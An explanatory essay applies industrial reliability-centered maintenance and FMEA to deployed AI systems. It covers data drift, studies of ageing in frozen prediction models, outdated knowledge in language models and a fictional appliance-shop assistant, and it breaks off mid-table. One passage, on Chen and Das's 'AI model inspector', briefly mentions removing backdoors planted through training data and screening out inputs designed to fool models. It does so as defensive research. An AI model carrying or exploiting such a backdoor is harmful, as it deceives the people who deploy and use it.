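# Maintaining deployed AI models with the methods of industrial maintenance

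## What do maintenance engineers do, and what is there to maintain in an AI system?

Maintenance keeps equipment able to do what its users need. In aviation, power generation and manufacturing, it has become an engineering discipline. Maintenance engineers decide which failures matter, look for early signs of them, test protective devices that are seldom needed in ordinary operation, and make repairs only where they help. Their best-known method is reliability-centered maintenance (RCM), in which they choose maintenance tasks based on the consequences of each failure and whether a task can prevent it. *Iof-maint* (2024), a formal vocabulary for maintenance records, describes RCM as the most common way of developing a maintenance strategy since the 1970s.

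Organisations that run AI systems have a similar job. A deployed AI system is a model in real use together with the software, instructions, data sources, tools and safeguards around it. It can stop doing what its users need even if nobody has changed the model. Whether the engineers' methods suit such a system depends on what those methods assume about failure, and engineers developed them mainly for airliners.

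### From fixed-age overhaul to RCM

Airlines once believed that mechanical parts wear out, so an old unit was more likely to fail than a new one, and that more frequent overhauls were better. Under the resulting "hard-time" policy, mechanics removed each unit at a set age, took it apart and rebuilt it, whatever its condition. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 jet, which the US aviation regulator (the FAA) authorised in 1959, set overhaul ages for 339 items.

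Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, described how airline records contradicted that belief. Both men worked at United Airlines, and the US Department of Defense sponsored their report because it wanted a guide for military equipment. They recount a case from the spring of 1959 involving two piston engines. Few units of the Wright R-3350 reached the 1,300-hour overhaul limit, but inspectors who took apart the ones that did found the parts in very good condition and recommended a longer limit. The Pratt & Whitney R-2800 had a low failure rate and many units reached the limit, but the same inspectors judged the parts too worn to run longer. Analysts who had plotted failures against age saw no reason to expect either engine's failure rate to change suddenly past the limit, and the airline extended the limit for both. The R-2800 eventually ran 3,300 hours between overhauls,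 despite adverse inspection reports at every extension.

A joint task force of the FAA and the airlines concluded in 1961 that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics". For many items the chance of failure did not rise with age, so no age limit could lower it. Overhaul could even do harm. From 1962 United tried a lighter "conditional overhaul", in which the workshop corrected the immediate fault, dealt with known points of wear and left the rest alone. These units aged much like fully rebuilt ones, but fewer of them failed soon after going back into service, which engineers call infant mortality.

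The airlines replaced age limits with decision diagrams, first for the Boeing 747 in 1968 and then, in revised form, for the Lockheed 1011 and the Douglas DC-10. The DC-10's first programme scheduled seven items for overhaul, compared with 339 in the DC-8's. Dropping the scheduled overhaul of engines cut the stock of spare engines by more than half, and Nowlan and Heap report no loss of reliability. Some of the gain must have come from the aircraft rather than the method, since they note that older designs often had fewer features that let a plane fly on safely after a part failed. The whole approach depended on those features. Designers had stopped trying to prevent every failure and worked instead to keep failures from affecting safety.

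### What counts as a failure, and what to do about it

An item's function is what its users require it to do, and to what standard. A functional failure occurs when the item no longer meets that standard, which can happen long before it stops working. The standard depends on use. An aircraft engine that burns a lot of oil is adequate for short flights, but it has failed if the flight is long enough to exhaust the oil supply. Engineers also need to list all of an item's functions, because otherwise they will miss some of the ways it can fail. An aircraft's braking system, for example, has to stop the aircraft, but also to provide steering on the ground and protect against skids.

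A failure mode is a particular way an item can fail, such as a blade breaking away from an engine's turbine. A potential failure is a detectable condition that shows a functional failure is approaching. Turbine blades work loose in their mounts well before they separate, and a mechanic can find the looseness by turning the turbine slowly and feeling the blades with a probe. Removing the engine at that stage prevents the dangerous failure and leaves only an inexpensive one.

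A hidden failure is one that the crew would not notice during normal duties. On one fleet of Boeing 747s in 1975, operating crews made 66.1 per cent of the failure reports that originated away from the maintenance base, and mechanics had to find much of the rest. Hidden failures are typical of protective devices. An engine's fire extinguisher, for example, may be dead for months without anyone knowing until there is a fire. Hidden failures are dangerous because they make it more likely that two items will be out of action at once. Two items that each fail once in 100 flights will both fail on the same flight about once in 10,000 flights, but if one is already dead at take-off, the chance of being without both is one in 100.

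Nowlan and Heap sort the consequences of failure into four classes. Safety consequences involve possible loss of the aircraft and the people in it. Operational consequences disrupt planned use, so the operator pays for lost service as well as the repair. Nonoperational consequences cost only the repair. The consequence of a hidden failure is exposure to a later, multiple failure. The class determines how much effort a failure deserves. Scheduled maintenance is compulsory when a failure affects safety or is hidden. For other failures, the decision depends on cost, and letting an item run until it fails can be the right choice.

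Mechanics have four basic tasks to choose from, each with its own conditions.

| Task | When it is worth doing | Aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection for potential failures (the "on-condition" task) | Inspectors can detect the warning condition, and it appears a fairly consistent time before the functional failure | Reading the brake-wear indicators of a DC-10 during overnight stops |
| Scheduled rework (overhaul at a set age) | Failures rise sharply at a known age, a large share of units survive to it, and rework restores their original resistance | Treating the roots of certain compressor blades in a JT4 engine every 6,000 hours |
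| Scheduled discard | Failures rise sharply at a known age, or, for parts critical to safety, tests predict no failures below the limit | Replacing a turbine disk in a JT9D engine after 15,000 flight cycles or 30,000 hours |
| Failure-finding (a test of a hidden function) | The crew would not notice the failure, and no other task works | Testing the engine fire-warning system before every flight |

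Maintenance can bring equipment up to the reliability its design allows, but no further. If that level is too low for safety, the equipment needs a redesign. A new aircraft has no service record, so its first maintenance programme uses cautious default answers, which the operator revises as evidence comes in.

### The seven questions

As RCM spread beyond aviation, many procedures took its name that had little in common with the original. The engineering society SAE responded in 1999 with a standard, JA1011, that sets out what a process must do to count as RCM; SAE International's *Evaluation Criteria for Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) Processes* (2024) is a revision of it. ReliaSoft's *RCM Background*, a help page from a maker of reliability software, lists the seven questions that the standard requires an analysis to answer. In plain words they are:

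1. What are the item's functions, and to what standard must it perform them in its present setting?
2. In what ways can it fail to fulfil them?
3. What events or conditions bring each of these failures about?
4. What are the immediate effects when one of them happens?
5. Why do those effects matter, for instance to safety, to operations or to cost?
6. What can people do to predict or prevent each failure, and how often?
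7. What should they do if no such task suits?

Answering all seven questions for a whole plant takes a lot of work. WBDG, an online guide to building design, uses a shorter set of four questions and reserves the rigorous analysis for three situations: failure could be catastrophic, a lighter analysis has left reliability or cost unacceptable, or the equipment is new to an organisation that does not yet understand how it fails. The last situation applies to many companies with a language model in service. SAE International addresses its standard to organisations with "physical assets or systems". A language model is hardly a physical asset, but the wording of the questions does not require one.

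### What can change around a frozen model

In this fictional example, a company sells household appliances online and runs a customer-service assistant on its website. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use. It rents a language model from a provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the model. The company has surrounded the model with written instructions, a store of 2,000 documents that the software searches for passages relevant to each question, a tool that looks up orders, and an output filter that blocks any reply containing another customer's personal data. The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week.

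The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same from week to week, but nearly everything else can change. Company staff rewrite the instructions, add and delete documents, connect new tools and adjust the filter. The provider may alter the serving software that runs the model, or retire or replace the model version. Customers buy new products and ask about them in new words, new customers arrive with other needs, and regular users may come to rely on answers they once double-checked. The company can track its own changes by keeping records, but it learns of the provider's changes only if the provider announces them or a test reveals them, and of changes among its customers only if it checks for them.

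*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) draws the boundary in the same place, including data, software, tools, memory and human oversight along with the model. In one example, an assistant for technicians retrieves a superseded repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it. The repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have broken. tianpan.co's *The 12-Month AI Feature Cliff* (2026), a blog post and so less authoritative, adds two slow changes that are easy to overlook. Patches to the instructions pile up and compound, and the company's own test questions age until they no longer resemble what customers ask.

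Change in the world outside the system is called drift, and it has two forms. If *x* is an input and *y* is its correct answer, or ground truth, then the cases the model receives follow a joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x). Either factor can change while the model's weights stay the same.

Drift in P(x), or covariate drift, is a change in what people ask. Suppose the assistant answers 98 per cent of questions about orders and returns correctly, but only 80 per cent of questions about warranties. When nine questions in ten concern orders and returns, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80 = 96.2 per cent. A year later, more of the appliances the company sold are breaking down, and warranty questions make up three in ten. Overall accuracy falls to 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 80 = 92.6 per cent, although the assistant's accuracy on each kind of question has not changed.

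Drift in P(y|x), or concept drift, is a change in the correct answer to the same question. If the company cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, a customer who asks to return a kettle bought three weeks ago should now be told "no" instead of "yes". Monitoring the questions would not reveal this change, because they look the same as before. Pan and colleagues therefore list declining performance on stable inputs as one sign of drift, and someone has to compare answers with the ground truth to detect it.

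For a system that looks things up, the line between the two forms depends on what counts as the input. If staff add the new return policy to the document store, the model receives the rule along with the question and may well give the new answer without any change to its weights. A conventional predictive model, such as one that scores loan applications from a fixed set of fields, can't be given new rules this way, so somebody usually has to retrain it when the relation between the fields and repayment changes.

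### The seven questions put to the assistant

The assistant's functions are to answer questions about orders, returns and warranties according to the company's current terms, to pass anything it cannot resolve to a human, and never to reveal one customer's data to another. Each function needs a standard. Staff check 200 random conversations a week, and at least 95 per cent of the answers must be right. Between 10 and 20 per cent of conversations should go to a human, so an assistant that hands over half of them, or none, has failed. Similarly, ReliaSoft gives the example of a hydraulic system that must supply 3,000 psi, give or take 200, where too much pressure is as much a functional failure as too little. No leak of customer data is acceptable.

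Some of the ways in which it can fall short, with brief answers to the remaining questions, are these:

| Failure mode | Effect | Consequence | Task, or what to do without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff change the return policy but leave the old page in the store | Customers get wrong answers about returns | Operational: complaints tie up staff | Check the store at every change of policy; check a sample of answers weekly |
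| The provider replaces the model version | Accuracy or the handover rate shifts overnight | Operational | Run a fixed set of test questions before the switch, or at once after it |
| A page about a discount outlives the offer | The assistant promises a discount that has ended | Nonoperational: the company honours it and deletes the page | Give the page an expiry date and discard it then |
| The filter loses its connection and passes every reply | None, until a reply contains somebody's data | Hidden | Send the filter a planted test reply at set intervals |
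| The model gives bad advice about a smell of gas | Possible injury | Safety | Redesign: send every such question to a fixed safety message and a human |

Analysts have to judge how finely to describe a failure mode. ReliaSoft reproduces a series of increasingly detailed descriptions from SAE's companion guide, from "pump set fails" down to a nut that somebody did not tighten, with the advice to stop at the level where the analyst can choose a remedy. For the outdated page, the useful description is probably that no named person has the job of deleting superseded documents.

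Most of the table fits the airline scheme easily. The test after a change of model version resembles what Nowlan and Heap call an event-oriented inspection, a special check after something that may have caused damage. The filter is a clear example of a hidden function. If it normally blocks about one reply a month, a month with no blocks is almost no evidence of whether it still works. Scheduled rework is the only basic task missing from the table.

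The consequence column fits less well. Nowlan and Heap hold that a hidden failure has no direct harmful effect, because the crew would notice the harm, and therefore that every safety-critical failure is evident. But an aircraft's crew are trained observers with instruments and a duty to report. The assistant's best-placed observers are its customers, who ask it questions because they do not know the answers. A fluent wrong reply, about a return or about gas, can do damage at once without the company noticing. The company may first learn of the error from a lawyer. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an airline chatbot that gave inaccurate information on bereavement fares. Ordinary accuracy therefore needs scheduled checks like those airlines reserve for functions their crews cannot see.

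Redesign also helps less than it does on an aircraft, where the standard remedy is to add a second unit that can take over. A second copy of the same AI model gives weaker protection. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents running on the same model tended to fail together. Multiplying their separate failure rates, as engineers do for two aircraft parts, would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail at once.

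### Earlier attempts to carry maintenance over to AI

Chen and Das (2023) presented an early version of the idea in *AI Maintenance*. They observed that cars need regular inspection, maintenance and monitoring, and asked why AI should be any different. They focus on robustness, meaning how a model performs on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs an attacker has designed to fool it.

The paper centres on a table that pairs car upkeep terms with AI terms. A collision test corresponds to an internal assessment of robustness, health monitoring to tracking a model's behaviour, wheel alignment to calibration (making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right), winter tyres to hardening the model, and a driving licence to ethics education. Chen and Das also outline an "AI model inspector", a procedure that tests a model, diagnoses its weaknesses, repairs them by fine-tuning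 or replacing parts, and tests it again. They sketch how it could remove a backdoor (a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data) and screen out abnormal inputs.

Chen and Das offer a proposal with illustrations. The individual techniques come from earlier research, but they report no deployed model that the inspector maintained, no interval at which inspection is worthwhile, and no comparison between an inspected model and a neglected one. Matching terms from the two fields doesn't show that models and machines fail in the same way. Chen and Das may also have drawn one wrong conclusion from the analogy. They write that a repaired model can break again, liken this to fatigue in a car, and conclude that some parts need to be updated or replaced regularly. That is close to the belief the airlines gave up, and the paper has no failure data to support it. Their account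 of monitoring is closer to RCM, because a model goes back for new data or an update when its performance drops markedly, whatever its age. Their repairs also assume access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model may not have.

Few proposals seem to apply RCM to AI by name, even in 2025 and 2026. The paper by Pan and colleagues is closely related. It carries over failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA, a systematic listing of failure modes with their causes, effects and priority), accelerated testing, failure reporting with corrective action, and the statistics of reliability growth, which track whether fixes make failures rarer. It is more careful than the car analogy about where familiar terms must change meaning. A "repair" may be a round of retraining or a tighter safeguard, and "exposure", which airlines count in flying hours, may be counted in task-hours or tool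 calls. Evidence that a system is reliable expires when the model, the documents or the tools change. However, the paper focuses more on defining and measuring failures than on RCM's own problem of choosing a scheduled task for each one.

Pan and colleagues do use field data, but from self-driving cars. The data cover 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test vehicles from four companies in California left autonomous mode. The researchers fitted a monthly trend to the number of these events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero once they allowed for how unevenly the events were scattered. The declines for Cruise and Pony AI were still distinguishable from zero after this adjustment. The study's other two cases are a laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of how errors spread through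 a perception system. None of the three cases involves a deployed language model.

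## Do deployed models wear out?

Airlines dropped most age limits on parts after finding that many parts do not become more likely to fail as they get older. Nowlan and Heap proposed an explanation of how items fail and a way to test for wear. We can use both to ask whether a model with frozen weights can wear out.

### Stress and resistance

In one model of failure from industrial maintenance, every item has some resistance to failure, and use puts stress on it. The item fails when the stress exceeds its remaining resistance. An aircraft tyre is the simplest case. Its tread is its resistance, and each landing removes a roughly predictable amount, so a mechanic who measures the tread can replace the tyre in time. Most parts fail less predictably. In one illustration, two nominally identical parts start with similar resistance and meet similar stress, yet one fails at 850 hours and the other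 at 1,300. An engine's fan blades can also withstand thousands of hours of normal running and still break under a sudden peak in stress, such as when a goose hits them.

A peak in stress can cause an item to fail immediately by exceeding its resistance, even if that resistance has stayed constant. If the item survives, the peak may lower its resistance permanently or temporarily, or make it decline faster from then on.

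For a frozen model, resistance is the range of inputs that it handles correctly, and use does not reduce it. The appliance company's assistant answers its last question of the week with exactly the same weights as its first. A confusing question may draw a bad answer, but it does the weights no lasting damage. Only the first of the four patterns therefore applies to them: resistance stays constant, and the stress rises above it. (The rest of the system is less immune. If the assistant saves notes about customers, one wrong note can spoil later answers.)

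Stress, for a model, is what users and the world demand of it. Unlike a gust of turbulence, a new demand often persists. For example, once a company shortens its return period, every later question about returns needs the new answer. Stress will eventually exceed resistance if stress keeps rising or resistance keeps falling while the other stays constant, and counting wrong answers alone doesn't show which one changed.

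One way to check whether a deployed model has worn out is to repeat an old test. A worn tyre performs worse on the runway where it once performed well. A frozen model, given last year's questions and marked against last year's answers, should get the same score, apart from random variation in its replies. If its score drops beyond that variation, somebody has changed the model or the software around it.

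### How engineers test for wear

Engineers look for wear using the conditional probability of failure, which is the chance that a unit that has reached a given age will fail in the next interval. Counting failures at each age does not reveal wear, because fewer units survive to the higher ages. Nowlan and Heap calculate this probability for the Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7 engine of the Boeing 737, using data from 58,432 hours of operation in the summer of 1974. The probability that an engine ran 1,000 hours after its last shop visit without failing was 0.692, and the probability that it ran 1,200 hours was 0.639. The difference, 0.053, is the share of all engines that failed between those ages. Dividing it by 0.692, the share still running at 1,000 hours, gives a conditional probability of failure of 0.077.

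In the next 200 hours, 0.050 of the original engines failed, a slightly smaller share than in the previous period. But only 0.639 of them were still running when the period began, so the risk to each surviving engine rose slightly, to 0.050 / 0.639 = 0.078.

By 2,000 hours that risk had reached 0.114, but an age limit could still have done more harm than good. If mechanics removed every engine that reached 1,000 hours, engines would run for 838 hours on average and the fleet would have 0.37 failures per 1,000 hours. With no limit, engines ran for 1,811 hours on average and the fleet had 0.55 failures per 1,000 hours. The limit would prevent about a third of the failures but more than double the number of engine removals.

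United's analysts drew such curves for many kinds of component over several years and found six patterns.

| Pattern | How the risk of failure changes with age | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A, the "bathtub" | High at first, then low and fairly steady, then rising sharply | 4% |
| B | Steady or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| C | Rising gradually, with no identifiable wear-out age | 5% |
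| D | Low when new, then rising quickly to a constant level | 89% for D, E and F together |
| E | Constant at all ages | |
| F | High at first, then constant or rising very slowly | |

Only the 6 per cent of items in patterns A and B had a pronounced wear-out age, and 89 per cent could not benefit from an age limit. The items that wore out were mostly simple ones, such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades, which can fail in only one or a few ways. A complex item has many failure modes, each with its own typical age, so its failures are more spread out. Of 50 new JT8D-7 engines, 21 failed before 2,000 hours. Their average age at failure was 861 hours, but the failures did not cluster around that age.

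The US Navy later made a similar study of its submarines. Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, by the Navy analyst Tim Allen, gives results for 52 types of component, from ship's whistles to turbine generators. After their early years, 71 per cent of the types failed at a steady rate, compared with 77 per cent in an earlier Navy study of surface ships. Another 12 per cent had a distinct wear-out age, nearly all of them valves or components that worked like valves. The remaining 17 per cent became steadily less reliable. The Navy's method may have blurred some cases of sudden wear-out, because most of the analyses reset a component's age only after a planned overhaul and ignored repairs in between.

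The Navy acted on the results. It had been replacing the torpedo-tube hydraulic cylinders on Trident submarines every 160 months. An engineer found no link between the cylinders' age and their failures. He also found that existing pressure tests gave enough warning, so he ended the scheduled replacements and avoided $2.3 million in costs. Reliabilityweb cautions that components may behave differently at ages nobody has observed.

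The shares differ between aircraft and ships, and Navy analysts attribute some of the wear on ships to salt water. There is no reason to expect the same percentages for AI models, but it is still useful to ask the question behind the curves, whether the risk to a surviving model rises with its age.

### Does the error of a predictive model grow with age?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), came close to an airline-style age study of conventional models. They defined a model's age as the time since its last training on current data. Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They left out any dataset with an abrupt change. They tested four standard kinds of model on each dataset: a penalised linear regression,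 a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

The researchers then simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from a random later time. They divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 1 meant no change. The error grew with age in 91 per cent of the 128 pairings of model and dataset. Some models held steady for years. One neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout.

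Vela and colleagues do not state how large a rise in error they counted as degradation, so their figure of 91 per cent is hard to interpret. They concluded that AI ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. This conclusion is too strong. The expected squared error of a frozen model *f* at time *t* is the average of (y − f(x))² over the cases that arrive at time *t*, where *x* is the input and *y* is the correct answer. Since *f* does not depend on *t*, its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers changes. Choosing the starting dates at random does not remove this cause, because every simulated model still faced data from a later period than its training data.

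The experiment does show that the same change in the world can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. In Nowlan and Heap's terms, the models differed in resistance. Some of the results also look quite unlike wear, which does not reverse on its own. Several models' errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, and the cycle was stronger in a neural network trained on three months of weather than in one trained on a full year.

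### Hospital risk models

Hospitals have some of the longest records of frozen models, and researchers there distinguish between two kinds of accuracy. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. Its usual measure, the AUROC or c-statistic, is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients given a 10 per cent risk fall ill.

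Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. Discrimination remained stable for all seven, but they increasingly overstated the risk of kidney injury. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a review that covers this study, the c-statistic, a measure of discrimination, stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent. An unchanged model that still predicted 7.7 per cent on average would by then have overstated the risk by about a quarter.

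Among the seven models, the overstatement grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis's doctoral thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), extended the comparison to deaths within 30 days of admission. There, one penalised regression drifted about as little as the random forest, so the difference is not simply between old and new techniques.

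The review's other, more extreme example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the predicted death rate rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent, while the actual rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent. The predictions can only have risen because the patients' recorded characteristics had become riskier. Both kinds of drift therefore occurred, as the mix of patients changed and so did the outcomes for patients with the same recorded characteristics.

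*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) tracked a model that predicts severe tooth loss, left unchanged since 2016, across US health surveys up to 2024. Its AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. But in 2016 there were about 101 actual cases for every 100 the model predicted, and by 2024 there were 79.

Other frozen models have stayed useful. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested six models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury in two German hospitals. AUROC did not differ significantly between years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. The calibration of the delirium and sepsis models shifted, but not enough to change the estimated benefit of acting on their alerts. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health-software company. Sepsis and delirium affected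 only about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, which makes a small decline hard to detect. The paper also cites a hospital elsewhere that switched off its sepsis model after the model's alerts more than doubled in the pandemic.

The clearest evidence against a fixed lifespan comes from Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score from the 2015 survey of US high-school students, froze it, and applied it to four later surveys. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 throughout. Calibration went up and down:

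| Survey | Age of the score | Reported attempts per 100 the score predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 years | 82.5 |
| 2019 | 4 years | 92.1 |
| 2021 | 6 years | 102.1 |
| 2023 | 8 years | 90.2 |

The score was at its worst after two years and almost exactly right after six. A newer model was not necessarily better. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the score from the 2019 survey and applied it to 2021, it was less well calibrated than the 2015 original. Some of the variation may come from changes in the surveys rather than the students, since the 2021 survey took place in autumn instead of spring, and the 2023 survey used tablets instead of paper and had a much lower response rate. This makes the cause of the variation less certain but matters less for the finding itself, because a deployed model also has to handle changes in data collection.

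Ma and colleagues also summarise much larger studies of suicide-risk models in health records, and the results conflict. One study found stable performance over about 13.1 million later visits and no consistent gain from rebuilding the model every year. Another found that a model's probabilities were wrong soon after it went into use.

For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year's admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The 2008 model was the worst at predicting deaths, with an AUROC of 0.852, about 0.03 below the 2017 model's 0.878. The 2013 model was the best, at 0.881, even though it was five years old.

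### Language models and dated knowledge

Some of the facts a language model learns stop being true. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) recounts that Lazaridou and colleagues showed early on that language models do worse the longer after their training period a text was written. Later research on eight models found that accuracy dropped sharply on medical questions whose answers had changed with new evidence. The models often gave the old answer, which dominates the literature they had learned from.

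Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separated changes in the world from errors in the model. They collected 1,342 facts with dated histories, such as who governs a state, coaches a team or owns a company. They count a fact as drifted if the correct answer at the model's training cutoff (the date its training data end) differs from the correct answer at a fixed later date. Drift therefore depends only on the world and the cutoff, not on the model's answers.

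Llama 2, a model with a cutoff of September 2022, gave two kinds of outdated answer. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf instead of Shapiro. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, so this answer became wrong only later. Asked who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff, so this answer was out of date from the start.

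The models gave outdated answers with no visible loss of confidence. Across six models, existing methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or signs of error did little better than chance at picking out drifted facts, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and it reached 0.80 to 0.93. Weights cannot record events after training, so the classifier presumably responds to signs that a fact is of a kind likely to change. Like the repairs Chen and Das proposed, it needs access to the model's internals.

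The age of a language model is hard to state. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial knowledge cutoffs in a single model, because different stages of training had added knowledge up to different dates. The cutoffs providers announced were sometimes wrong by months or years. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on clinical guidelines fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. This is likely because recent guidelines have had less time to be cited and discussed in the training text. When a language model goes into service, it is therefore already weak on the last few years before its cutoff.

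Scores can also fall after the cutoff for reasons other than ageing. Older test questions may have been in the training data, so a model can do well on them from memory and worse on newer ones of equal difficulty. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to help write new questions from scientific papers covering 26 months, and found no decline after the cutoff in eight leading models. It also had a language model reword existing questions on which others had reported a decline, without changing the solutions, and the decline disappeared. A decline that rewording can remove should not be taken as the speed at which a model's abilities decay. The answer naming the outdated governor, though, is wrong however the question is worded.

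### Did ChatGPT get worse?

In 2023 many users believed that ChatGPT was getting worse, and one much-discussed study seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models ChatGPT then used. In one task, the models had to decide whether a number was prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

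GPT-4's replies had shrunk from an average of 638 characters to about four. The June version skipped the reasoning and answered that nearly every number was composite, which was correct for half the numbers on the test. Without the instruction to reason, even the March version had scored only 59.6 per cent, so most of the drop came from the June version's failure to follow that instruction. Results on other tasks were mixed. For example, GPT-4 improved at questions that required combining several facts, while GPT-3.5 got worse at them.

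The first version of the study used only primes and showed an even larger fall, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported as from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular one. Providers rarely repeat the expensive training that creates capabilities, but they often adjust behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could really do the task.

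The revised study answers part of this objection. It used both primes and composites, so a version that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50 per cent, not 84. The two tests probably gave different results because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5. The March version apparently recognised easy composites and guessed at hard ones.

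A product that relied on the answers of GPT-4's March version could break in June even if a different prompt would have restored them. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point. But this was not wear, because the March and June versions were different items, and over the same three months one of the two models got worse at the task while the other improved. Problems that begin with a new version are closer to infant mortality, the early failures of new equipment, than to wear-out.

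### What a model's age measures

Calendar age, then, is only a proxy for changes in the world and in the system around the model, and it is a better proxy when those changes are regular. Airlines similarly measure the age of most equipment in flying hours, but they count landings for parts that wear most during take-off and landing, because two aircraft with the same hours may have made very different numbers of flights. Months are a reasonable measure for a model that answers questions about office-holders, since elections and resignations keep happening. They are a poor measure for the appliance company's assistant, which may stay accurate through a year without policy changes but can become wrong overnight when the return policy changes. The company would learn more by counting policy changes, product launches and provider updates.

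Nobody seems to have drawn the airlines' kind of curve for deployed AI models. The nearest equivalent comes from simulations by Vela and colleagues, who plotted the probability that a model's squared error was still less than double its original value. That probability declined with age, at rates that varied with the model and the data. The plot is not a true survival curve, because a model's error can double and later fall back below that level.

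It is also statistically difficult to separate the effect of a model's age from that of the date. An airline's analysts could do this for engines because the airline had engines of many different ages on any given day. A company with one model cannot, because the model's age and the date advance together. Pooling the records of a thousand companies that rent the same version doesn't help much, since a fact that goes out of date does so for all of them at once. Separating the two effects requires models trained at different times and tested on the same cases, as in the Hong Kong study, where the five-year-old model performed best.

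## How are the possible failures of a deployed model found and ranked?

If age is a poor guide to when a model will fail, the people who run it need to know how it can fail and which failures to deal with first. Engineers usually use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for this, a method that dates from military projects of the 1940s. A team goes through a system function by function, lists what could go wrong with each, and scores each possible failure. The procedure is easy to apply to an AI system, but it is harder to know what the scores mean or whether the list is close to complete.

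### Filling in the table

The team first sets the boundary of its analysis. For the appliance company's customer-service assistant, a sensible boundary includes the model, everything the company has put around it, and the staff who maintain the system and take over difficult conversations. It excludes the provider's training process, which the company cannot inspect. FIU (2012), a set of engineering course notes, recommends a team of five to seven people, including outside suppliers. A company that rents its model from a large provider probably won't get anyone from the provider to join, so its team will have to guess at some causes of failure.

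Next, the team lists the system's functions and asks how each could fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a study of image generators, sorted failures into types that also work well as a checklist for this step. A function can stop working, work only in part, go too far, or do something nobody intended. The assistant's output filter, for example, could pass every reply, miss personal data in an unusual format, or block replies that contain only the customer's own address.

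For each failure mode, the team records the effect, the cause and any existing check, then gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity runs from trivial to catastrophic, and occurrence from very rare to very frequent. Detectability is scored in reverse, so a 10 means the existing checks are least likely to catch the failure. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which ranges from 1 to 1,000.

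A factory inspector can catch a faulty part before it ships, but the assistant's replies reach customers within seconds, and most of the company's checks find a failure only after some customers have encountered it. The detectability score (D) in this illustrative table therefore rates how likely the checks are to catch a failure before it has done much harm.

| Function | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Existing check | S | O | D | RPN |
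|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about returns | Quotes the old return period, because nobody deleted the superseded page | Customers send goods back too late and complain | Weekly sample of 200 conversations | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Quote current terms | Promises a discount that has ended, because its page had no expiry date | The company honours it | None, and customers have no reason to complain | 2 | 7 | 8 | 112 |
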